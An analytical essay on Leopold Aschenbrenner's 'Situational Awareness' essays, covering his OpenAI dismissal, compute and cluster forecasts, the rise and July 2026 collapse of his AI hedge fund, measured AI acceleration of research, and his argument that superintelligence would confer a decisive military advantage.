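# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and its call to the US government

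## The essays, their author and his reasons for publishing

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a series of essays about the future of artificial intelligence. Aschenbrenner published it online in June 2024, when he was 22 and had recently lost his job at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work of a skilled human, was plausible by 2027. By 2030, he expected superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans across all intellectual work. He concluded that superintelligence would determine military power, that the companies building it could not keep it from spies, and that the US government would end up in charge. The series went viral (Fortune, 2025).

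Aschenbrenner came to AI from economics. He grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19 with degrees in mathematics, statistics and economics. In early 2022 he joined the Future Fund, a four-person foundation that planned to give away billions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund and FTX both collapsed that November, when Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light. Aschenbrenner then joined OpenAI's new superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems whose work humans can no longer check.

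### The dismissal from OpenAI

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that, according to one source, OpenAI had fired him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information. They did not know what the information was.

Aschenbrenner's account of his firing comes from a four-and-a-half-hour conversation with a friend, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, which Patel released as *Leopold Aschenbrenner* on the same day as the essays. Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign states. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so. The alleged leak involved a different document, a brainstorming document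 on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, which he said was common practice at OpenAI. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He also said OpenAI told him that the earlier warning over the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than just warning him.

In The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

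The accounts disagree about the reasons, and their dates are also hard to reconcile. The Times report concerns a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. In a statement quoted by CryptoSlate, OpenAI said it had dealt with this breach and told the board before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner says the incident that alarmed him happened after he had written a memo as an employee. Either he and OpenAI mean different incidents, or one of them has the order wrong.

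### What the series contains

The essays run to 165 pages in the version Aschenbrenner announced on his blog. In Part I, he extrapolates recent trends to AGI by 2027. Part II describes an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that follows once AI systems do AI research. Part III covers four challenges: building a trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips that run as one computer, securing the laboratories against espionage, controlling systems smarter than their makers, and staying ahead of China. In Part IV, Aschenbrenner predicts "The Project", a government-led effort to build AGI, and in Part V he closes with an appeal to the few people who, in his view, understand what is coming.

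### Counting the orders of magnitude

All of this depends on the calculations in Part I, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner counts progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. He measures growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency gains from better algorithms. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power counts as one OOM, the same as a tenfold increase in chips.

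Computing power for the leading systems had grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year for 15 years, mainly because companies kept spending more. Better algorithms had added roughly another 0.5 OOM a year. The best evidence for the algorithmic rate comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2021. The research group Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, though with wider error bars.

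Together these make 1 OOM a year, or 4 OOMs (a factor of 10,000) over the four years from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's best guess was higher, about 5 OOMs, because he thought investment might increase computing power by closer to 3 OOMs than 2.

| OOMs of effective compute | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four years at trend | Aschenbrenner's range to end of 2027 |
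|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6 (best guess 5) |

Aschenbrenner gets from growth in effective compute to AGI by comparing models to people. He says GPT-2, from 2019, had roughly the abilities of a preschooler, and GPT-4 those of a smart high-school student. If the same increase in effective compute produces the same increase in ability, the next jump should lead to something like an expert with a PhD. But if the trend merely continues, the next increase in compute would be a little smaller than the last. The two match only under his more optimistic view of spending.

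The sum also leaves out "unhobbling", his term for changes that release abilities a model already has, such as letting it work through a problem step by step instead of answering immediately. The evaluation group METR found that the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of a set of tasks, and nearly 40% once it had better follow-up training, tools and software that let it act as an agent.

Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain to come from giving models more time to think. He equated 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces) with a minute of human thought. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, or a few minutes of thought, while a model that could use millions would have the equivalent of months. Experiments with the board game Hex suggested that extra thinking time can substitute for training, and he estimated that, if language models behaved similarly, the gain might equal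 3 more orders of magnitude of training. A chatbot that could also operate a computer and absorb a company's documents would be something like a remote worker.

This explains his rather demanding definition of AGI, a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Once such a system exists, a laboratory could run the equivalent of many millions of researchers. He thought they might make a decade of algorithmic progress, or five orders of magnitude at the usual rate, in a year or less. In *The Project*, the fourth part of the series, he describes this intelligence explosion as under way by 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence by 2030.

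Aschenbrenner admits that he used to find it suspicious that AGI should arrive in this particular decade. He changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty is about how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI requires, and that the world is passing through them unsustainably fast. He expected about ten in the 2020s. After that, he argues, spending will reach the limits of what companies and economies can afford, and progress will slow. On this view, if AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, it may be a long way off.

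The weak point in Aschenbrenner's argument is the step from inputs to abilities. Patel compared it to predicting the date of the moon landing from the supply of rocket fuel. He also pointed out that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and developers were running out of text. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a cleaned-up copy of much of the internet holds only about 30 trillion. Aschenbrenner wrote that this "data wall" might stall progress, but he bet that the laboratories would find a way for models to learn from their own practice.

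In August 2024, Kannegieter argued in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. He described his article as a survey of the obstacles to AGI by 2027. His objection was fair given the evidence at the time.

AI progress has not stalled. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which puts them much closer to the remote worker Aschenbrenner described than to the chatbots of 2024. They have not yet met his own test, which is to fully automate the work of an AI researcher, and his forecast has a year left to run.

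### Why he went public

Aschenbrenner believed that almost nobody was prepared. He put the number of people with "situational awareness" at a few hundred, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories. He expected Washington to treat AI as it had treated Covid, first with neglect and then with enormous force. In February 2020 he had expected the epidemic but not the reaction to it, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last part of the series, he writes that his scariest realisation was that no "crack team" is coming to handle the problem.

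Aschenbrenner wrote, "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better." He argued that a government that stepped in two years before an intelligence explosion could secure the laboratories and prepare its officials. If it waited until the explosion was under way, the secrets would already have been stolen.

He also told Patel that he saw publishing as a duty to the United States and its national security, and called himself "a bit of a speech deontologist", someone who believes in saying what he thinks whatever the consequences. By his account, he had acted on this belief by giving up OpenAI equity worth close to a million dollars, because accepting it meant signing a non-disclosure agreement. However, he was also launching an investment firm to bet on the essays' forecast.

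Aschenbrenner's appeal to the laboratories' weak security fits least well with his other reasons for publishing. When Patel asked what the companies should do, he said that they could not yet withstand even ordinary economic espionage, and went on, "I probably wouldn't be talking about this stuff if the labs were." He then added, "I wouldn't want to wake up the CCP more," referring to the Chinese Communist Party. This is an argument from consequences, which a speech deontologist would not need. He weighed the good of alarming Americans against the harm of alerting Beijing, and decided that theft was already so easy that silence would protect very little. That may be right about what China could steal in 2024, but it leaves open how hard China would try. Moments earlier he had told Patel that security needs to stay ahead of how seriously the CCP takes AGI, so by his own reasoning anything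 that makes the CCP take it more seriously does some harm.

Comparing Aschenbrenner with Leo Szilard makes the difficulty clearer. Szilard, a physicist who saw early that an atomic bomb might be possible, appears repeatedly in the series. The chapter on laboratory security in Situational Awareness opens with him and Edward Teller pressing Niels Bohr to keep new fission results secret from the Nazis. Aschenbrenner told Patel a related story. When Enrico Fermi's measurements showed that graphite would work in a reactor, Szilard pushed him not to publish, despite furious objections. German physicists had ruled out graphite and kept using heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a key reason their project failed. Szilard warned the US government privately, drafting the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939.

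Aschenbrenner published his warning on a website. In his defence, he revealed nothing equivalent to the graphite measurements. He wrote that the series draws on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, and he urged the laboratories to guard their technical methods much more closely. He had also tried a private warning at OpenAI, which by his account got him into trouble. But the results that Szilard wanted to hold back were sensitive because they suggested that a bomb could be built at all. The corresponding message in 2024 was that superintelligence would be decisive for national power. Aschenbrenner told Patel that neither the CCP nor the American security establishment had grasped this yet, and he published it where both could read it, which is why critics accuse him of feeding the race he warned about.

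He answers such complaints by saying that his main claim about The Project is "not normative, but descriptive," and he told Patel much the same about his views on China. Part of the series is descriptive. He wanted to challenge the assumption, common among his friends in San Francisco, that private companies would remain in control to the end, and one can predict a government takeover without wanting it. He told Patel that he had "very mixed feelings" about the idea.

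Yet in the same essay Aschenbrenner argues that The Project is the only way, and calls it the only sane option. He also makes recommendations in *Parting Thoughts*, where his principles include that America must lead and that its AI companies must put the national interest first. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads the series as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Dubach is right to read it as a call to action but overstates what it calls for, since Aschenbrenner thought a joint venture or a defence contract more likely than outright state ownership.

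The descriptive reading has a further problem. Aschenbrenner predicted how officials would act once they believed that superintelligence was close, and he published the essays so that more people would come to believe it was. His claim that the government would get involved could be a neutral forecast, since he treated its involvement as certain. But he treated the timing as open and argued for an early date, so he was trying to influence when it would happen.

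## The trillion-dollar cluster and the fund that bet on it

Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI assumes that someone will pay for ever larger clusters of AI chips. In the essays and in his conversation with Patel, he projected the size of the largest training cluster up to 2030. He measured size in equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that leading laboratories were buying at the time.

| Year | H100-equivalent chips | Cost | Power |
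|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | about 10,000 (25,000 older A100s) | about $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW, a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW, more than most US states use |
| 2030 | 100 million | $1 trillion | 100 GW, over 20% of US electricity |

In the projection, chips and power grow tenfold every two years, which continues Part I's trend of half an order of magnitude a year through the end of the decade. Cost rises only about 2,000-fold over the eight years while the number of chips rises 10,000-fold, so the projection assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper.

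The table covers only the largest training cluster. Aschenbrenner expected companies to use most of their chips to run finished models for customers, and he thought total AI investment would reach $1 trillion a year by 2027. He also told Patel that his best guess for "true AGI" was a cluster in the 10 GW range. He expected the 10 GW cluster in 2028, which is later than his headline prediction of AGI by 2027. When Patel pressed him on this, he said the cluster might come early.

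### Money, power and location

Aschenbrenner said that the $100 million often given as the cost of GPT-4 was only the price of renting the chips for a few months. A company that wants the biggest cluster in the world has to build it. He reasoned that once clusters cost hundreds of billions of dollars, the industry would need about $100 billion a year in AI revenue to justify them.

He thought that was achievable. Microsoft Office had more than 300 million subscribers, and if a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, annual revenue from it would pass $100 billion. $100 is the value of a few hours of an office worker's labour. He also extrapolated that if AI revenue reached $10 billion by the end of 2024 and kept doubling every six months, it would approach $100 billion in 2026. Large technology companies could then borrow much of the remaining money by issuing bonds.

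Aschenbrenner worried more about electricity than about chips. Companies can buy more chips if they pay enough, but US power production had barely grown for decades, and a 100 GW cluster would need a fifth of that output. He considered natural gas the obvious fast solution, because the United States has plenty and can drill new wells quickly. He blamed climate commitments, including technology companies' own clean-energy pledges, for holding it back. If Americans would not accept gas, he wanted them to loosen the rules on permits, environmental review and transmission lines, so developers could build solar farms, batteries and small reactors in years rather than decades.

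Aschenbrenner urged speed because the clusters might otherwise be built abroad. Gulf states were offering money and energy, and several companies were interested. He compared building the clusters there to putting the Manhattan Project's infrastructure under a foreign dictatorship's control. A host government could let others steal the models, or it could seize the chips. Even the threat of seizure would give it influence over AGI.

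### How the projection compares with 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast of the power available to training clusters has held up well so far. Epoch AI projected in late 2025 that several sites would reach about 1 GW during 2026, including Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana and xAI's in Memphis. This matches his forecast for 2026, though a site's total power is an upper limit on what any one training run can use. Planned spending has exceeded his forecast. His rough estimate of AI investment in 2026 was $500 billion, and in February of that year Bloomberg put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $650 billion, most of it for AI.

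AI revenue grew roughly on the schedule he expected. In a November 2026 letter to investors, he put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion in October, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026). OpenAI had reported more than $20 billion for 2025, which brought their combined total above $100 billion. But his idea of who pays has changed. In 2024 he imagined 100 million office workers paying $100 a month. One of the routes to $1 trillion in the 2026 letter is 50,000 businesses each spending $20 million a year.

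The largest cloud companies were also on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Aschenbrenner had treated borrowing mainly as a way to build faster, but the Bank is concerned that if profits disappoint, losses at one company will spread to its lenders and suppliers.

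The companies and Washington ignored Aschenbrenner's advice on where to build the clusters. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, inside a planned 5 GW campus that the Trump administration had backed.

### Does cluster size still predict ability?

The harder problem for the forecast is what the clusters are for. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations.

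That is surprisingly little compared with Aschenbrenner's projections. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. His million-chip cluster for 2026 would therefore finish 10^26 operations in about three days, and his 2024 cluster would take about a month. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which was trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so these Claude models used less than five times as much computing power. The trend in Aschenbrenner's table implies a hundredfold increase between 2022 and 2026.

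Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, who always counted algorithms alongside chips and told Patel that "compute is actually overrated". But he gave the two roughly equal weight, and he still does in the November letter, according to 凤凰网. By its account, the letter has effective compute growing tenfold a year, with hardware and algorithms each contributing about threefold. Kaplan's figures suggest that the split is far from equal for at least one leading company.

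Nobody can therefore use the size of the largest cluster to predict when AGI will arrive. A laboratory with good enough methods might build it with well under 10 GW, and without those methods even 10 GW might not be enough. Clusters still matter, and Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and companies need them to serve customers. That demand was enough to make the owners of chips and power plants very valuable, as Aschenbrenner had bet it would.

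### Why he started a fund

Aschenbrenner had never managed money when he announced his investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, alongside the essays. His anchor investors were the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, the investor Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. They and others put in $225 million, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026).

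He gave Patel several reasons for starting the firm. If he was right about AGI, it would make a great deal of money. It would also leave him independent, with no employer to restrict what he said. And he wanted to assemble a "brain trust" of people who understood AI well enough to advise others as events sped up. He predicted that the firm would have "way more situational awareness" than New York's money managers, a remark that PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet* reported a year later. But he knew that an investor can be right about a technology and still go bankrupt before it pays off, and he said that "not blowing up is task number one and two."

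For two years the strategy worked extremely well. The fund invested in companies that supply AI developers: chip and memory makers, data-centre operators, power suppliers, and bitcoin miners that could use their electricity contracts for AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund's largest disclosed holding in early 2026 was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. The fund also bet that the share prices of software companies such as Adobe would fall, by selling them short, because Aschenbrenner thought AI would soon do what their products do.

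The fund had over $1.5 billion under management in October 2025. Its disclosed US holdings rose from just over $200 million at the end of 2024 to $5.5 billion a year later and $13.7 billion in March 2026, according to 证券时报's *大跌67%！“AI股神”道歉，基金资产急剧缩水* (2026). These filings are a poor guide to the fund's size because they leave out short sales and foreign shares, and count an option at the full value of the shares it covers. The March total included $8.46 billion of put options, which are bets that prices will fall, against chip companies, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026).

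### The collapse of July 2026

By the summer the fund was borrowing heavily. Son reported leverage of as much as 400%, or $4 of investments for each $1 of the fund's own money. At that level a 25% fall in prices wipes out the investor's stake. During July the four largest holdings from the March filing, Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, each fell by more than 35%. Faber (2026) reported in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that the software shares the fund had bet against rose, so both sides of the portfolio lost money at once. The banks that had lent to the fund issued margin calls, demands for more cash to back the loans.

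Aschenbrenner first tried to raise the money by selling Anthropic shares. Anthropic has to approve transfers of its private stock, so he could approach only firms that already owned some. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that on Wednesday 29 July the fund offered a handful of these firms a 20% discount, with a 12-hour deadline. David Mann, an investor the fund called, immediately concluded that the fund was in trouble.

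The sale did not go through, although the headline of Dina's article suggests that it did. According to 张's *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, a group led by Greenoaks and Sequoia agreed to pay $3.5 billion that night, and the fund pulled out on Thursday morning. By then the fund had another buyer, Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel, which took about $16 billion of its public positions in less than 36 hours, at a discount of more than 10%. The fund repaid its loans and kept its private holdings.

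AI shares recovered almost immediately. In August the US securities regulator sent subpoenas to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America about the timing of trades, according to 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026). The inquiry was at an early stage and the regulator had accused nobody of wrongdoing. Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run and partly blamed short sellers who had targeted his holdings, but he also took full responsibility for the loss.

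### How much the fund lost

Published figures for the loss vary widely. On 30 July, CNBC called it a $24 billion fund, and a day later it reported that the fund had fallen from $45 billion to about $10 billion. *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026) gives an estimate of $30 billion, and a Free Press headline gave $35 billion.

The fund reported a gain of 439% for the first half of 2026 and a loss of 67% in July. Together these put it up about 78% for the year, close to the figure of about 80% that Aschenbrenner gave investors. If the 67% loss was $30 billion, the fund had about $45 billion before it and about $15 billion after. The $24 billion figure may be old, because the fund was up 270% at the end of May and must have grown by nearly half in June. The reported remainder of $10 billion is lower than this calculation gives, so at least one of the figures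 is imprecise.

Klotter (2026) wrote in *Nicht schon wieder* that the fund lost 92% of its value in 2026. That number matches the fall in the shares the fund discloses to regulators, not its returns. Someone who invested in January was still well ahead after July, while someone who invested on 1 July had lost two-thirds of their money.

### Rebuilding

Aschenbrenner was soon investing again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, reported a $400 million bet on 6 August, although Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* dates the fund's return to public markets to September. By 30 September the fund owned more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian cloud company, whose shares then fell 58% in October. Nobody outside the fund knows whether it still held them. If it did, it lost about $255 million, or only 2–3%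 of a $10 billion fund. Because the fund was not using borrowed money this time, the same kind of mistake would have done far less damage.

In July he promised investors that the fund would not borrow again, but by November he was talking to banks about a relaunch with new leverage and perhaps new capital in 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which drew on the Financial Times. His next letter, dated 24 November, was more cautious. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that the fund was hiring a chief risk officer and was not borrowing or taking new money for now, but that Aschenbrenner might borrow again at lower levels. He promised investors "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never", close to what he had told Patel before he started.

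The letter reported a 65% loss for the third quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year to September. Both figures fit the earlier numbers if the fund gained about 6% in August and September. Anthropic, the fund's largest private holding, went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Aschenbrenner's forecasts have not become more cautious since the collapse. He predicted superintelligence by 2030 in the essays, and the date in the letter is 2028.

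### The conflict of interest

Garfinkle (2025) reported in *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* that some former colleagues accuse Aschenbrenner of repackaging familiar AI hype as a pitch for a hedge fund. The essays urged the United States to build power plants and data centres as fast as possible. The fund owned shares in companies that build them, and those shares would rise if readers believed the essays, whether or not AGI was near.

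His defenders can reply that he put money behind views he had already published, which most forecasters never do. He was also open about it, since Patel introduced him as the founder of an investment firm at the start of the interview. This answers the charge of insincerity better than the charge of bias, because a fund manager also earns fees on other people's money, and one who has raised billions on a forecast stands to lose money by abandoning it.

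Aschenbrenner was due to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, on the weekend after the collapse. wallstreetONLINE's *Kurz vor dem Anthropic-IPO* (2026) notes that the marriage raises compliance questions, given how much of the fund is in Anthropic shares. Those questions concern access to confidential information, not whether the essays were right.

### What the returns say about AGI

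The fund's performance is a poor test of the essays, though admirers treated it as one when the fund was up 1,000%, and critics did the same in July. The share prices of chip and power companies depend on how much the technology industry spends and how that compares with what investors already expected. Spending could soar in a bubble that never leads to AGI, or disappoint investors for a year while AGI stays on schedule.

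The July loss is even less informative, because it depended so much on the size of the bets. The Kelly criterion, a formula traders use, gives the bet size that maximises long-run growth. In its simplest form, it sets the size of a position, as a multiple of the investor's capital, equal to the expected return above cash divided by the variance of returns. For shares with a volatility of 50% a year, a multiple of four makes sense only if the investor expects them to beat cash by 100 percentage points a year. Short positions can reduce the volatility, but in July they made the losses worse. According to 虎嗅网, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran wrote in August that the problem was how conviction had affected the management of positions, not the AI bet itself. Stanciuc reached a similar conclusion.

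The economy and AI research provide more direct evidence about the forecast, and that evidence is mixed. US economic growth was on track for about 3% in 2026, compared with the 10% or more that Aschenbrenner has predicted, and unemployment was 4.1% in October, as Lutz notes. AI is clearly speeding up work inside the laboratories, where he expected the effects to show first. His new letter predicts that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027, and 95% by November. According to 凤凰网, he concedes that he assumed the curve behind those dates rather than fitting it to data.

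## Superintelligence as a decisive military advantage, and whether saying so starts a race

Aschenbrenner's military argument rests on the same forecast as his latest investor letter, that AI systems will soon do most AI research. In his chapter on China, he argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. He gets there in four steps:

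1. Automated researchers make about a decade of progress in AI within a year or so, which turns AGI into superintelligence.
2. Superintelligent systems solve robotics and speed up the rest of science and engineering, including weapons. A century of technological progress fits into less than a decade.
3. At that speed, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress.
4. A lead of that size lets one country destroy another's nuclear forces before it can use them.

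### How far AI has sped up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

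Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

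The twofold speed-up and Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year measure different things. METR measured total progress, which includes growth in computing power, while Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up applies only to algorithms. He gave algorithms and computing power equal weight, so if only algorithms sped up tenfold, total progress would rise from 1 order of magnitude a year to 5.5. His intelligence explosion would therefore appear on METR's measure as a speed-up of roughly 5.5 times, assuming the measure rises steadily with effective compute. By the same rough arithmetic, a doubling in the rate of total progress suggests Anthropic's algorithms are already improving about three times as fast as before.

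Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), although it had automated some parts of the work. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). A few weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu may have meant any help that AI gives to researchers, but a major factor should still be visible in the overall pace of R&D.

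Making researchers faster does not speed up research by the same amount, because they also need chips to run experiments. Aschenbrenner listed this as a possible bottleneck but did not think it would stop the intelligence explosion. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The first step of Aschenbrenner's argument therefore looks much more plausible than it did in 2024, at least at one company, but nobody has yet seen a decade of progress in a year.

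### From software to weapons

Aschenbrenner expects the explosion to start with work that AI can do on a computer and then spread. He told Patel that factory workers would at first wear glasses and earpieces so an AI could instruct them, which would make anyone a skilled technician. Robots would follow and build more robot factories. In the essays, he suggests that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year.

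So far AI has helped much less with physical work, and more ideas do not produce more technology if people cannot test them any faster. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also reports that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

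Weapons take longer still, because armed forces have to build them in quantity and learn to use them. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Countries move faster when they are frightened, as the three-year Manhattan Project showed. Aschenbrenner's robots might remove some of these delays, but factories running at today's speed would have to build the first few million. The second step is therefore weaker than the first, because a country could have superintelligence for some years before it had the arsenal he describes.

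### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the military value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he puts 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers died, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, a ratio of between 70 and 170 to 1. He told Patel it was 100 to 1. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. The coalition had better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth aircraft, all of which the Iraqis could have understood.

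The political scientist Stephen Biddle disputed this reading of the war in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He argued that technology produced such lopsided losses only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as digging their tanks in badly and failing to post sentries. In simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply either when the Americans fought without their advanced equipment or when the Iraqis corrected their errors. A large technological lead was not enough to win in Vietnam or Afghanistan. But those were guerrilla wars, and Aschenbrenner is writing about destroying another state's armed forces.

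The comparison also depends on how much technological progress in general speeds up. At twice the normal pace, a two-year lead would be worth four years, and armies four years apart in technology are fairly evenly matched. It would take roughly a tenfold speed-up to make a two-year lead worth 20. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison may not hold for a rival that does.

### Could it defeat a nuclear deterrent?

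Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, so countries hide some of their weapons, mostly on submarines and mobile launchers. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make retaliation impossible. Better sensors would find the submarines, millions of tiny drones would sabotage the launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.

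Scholars of nuclear strategy were worrying about better sensors well before Aschenbrenner's essays, so he is extending a trend that specialists recognise. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), found that the United States had considerable success tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and remote sensing were making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

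But the attack has to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying any one of them. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A missile defence with a 90% chance of stopping each surviving missile raises the chance of escaping retaliation to about 90%. The attacker would still have about a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city, and cannot rehearse the attack. Superintelligence might improve all these numbers, but the other side can use AI as well. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues that AI could help the side that is hiding, by generating decoys and false signals.

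Fear of such an attack could do damage even if the attack would fail. Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that what a rival believes about AI may matter as much as what AI can do. A government that expects to lose its deterrent might build more warheads, or prepare to launch them at the first warning.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that he was unsure how easy it would be to gain a decisive military advantage. He was fairly confident that a country with superintelligence, two years and robots would gain one. He also thought a lead of only months might be enough, through hacking, new bioweapons or the manipulation of enemy generals, and compared this to the few hundred Spaniards who toppled the Aztec empire. The Spaniards had tens of thousands of local allies, which supports his point about manipulation but makes the technology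 look less decisive. His case against a treaty depends on the claim about months, which is much more speculative than the claim about years.

### Why he rejects a treaty between equals

Aschenbrenner objects that arms control would be unstable. He told Patel that the nuclear agreements of the 1980s worked because cheating would have achieved so little. If two countries have 10,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 10,000 more, each can still destroy the other. If neither has any, the first to build one has an enormous advantage. As an example, he says that because most of Europe had disarmed after the First World War, a crash programme in the 1930s gave Germany a modern air force that its neighbours could not match.

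Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty to slow down on the edge of superintelligence would resemble an agreement to hold zero nuclear weapons. Each side would be tempted to break out because, as he put it, "If we can get three months ahead, we win." Each would also know that the other was tempted, and would want to go first.

Patel replied that AI might be easier to control than nuclear weapons. Satellites can detect a giant data centre and the power it uses, and unlike a submarine it cannot move. If one country cheated, the other could destroy its cluster with a cruise missile. Aschenbrenner took this as a further reason for alarm, because the country that was behind would be tempted to strike before it was too late. The leader might then have to resort to what he called "a terrible option", protecting its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy had protected West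 Berlin.

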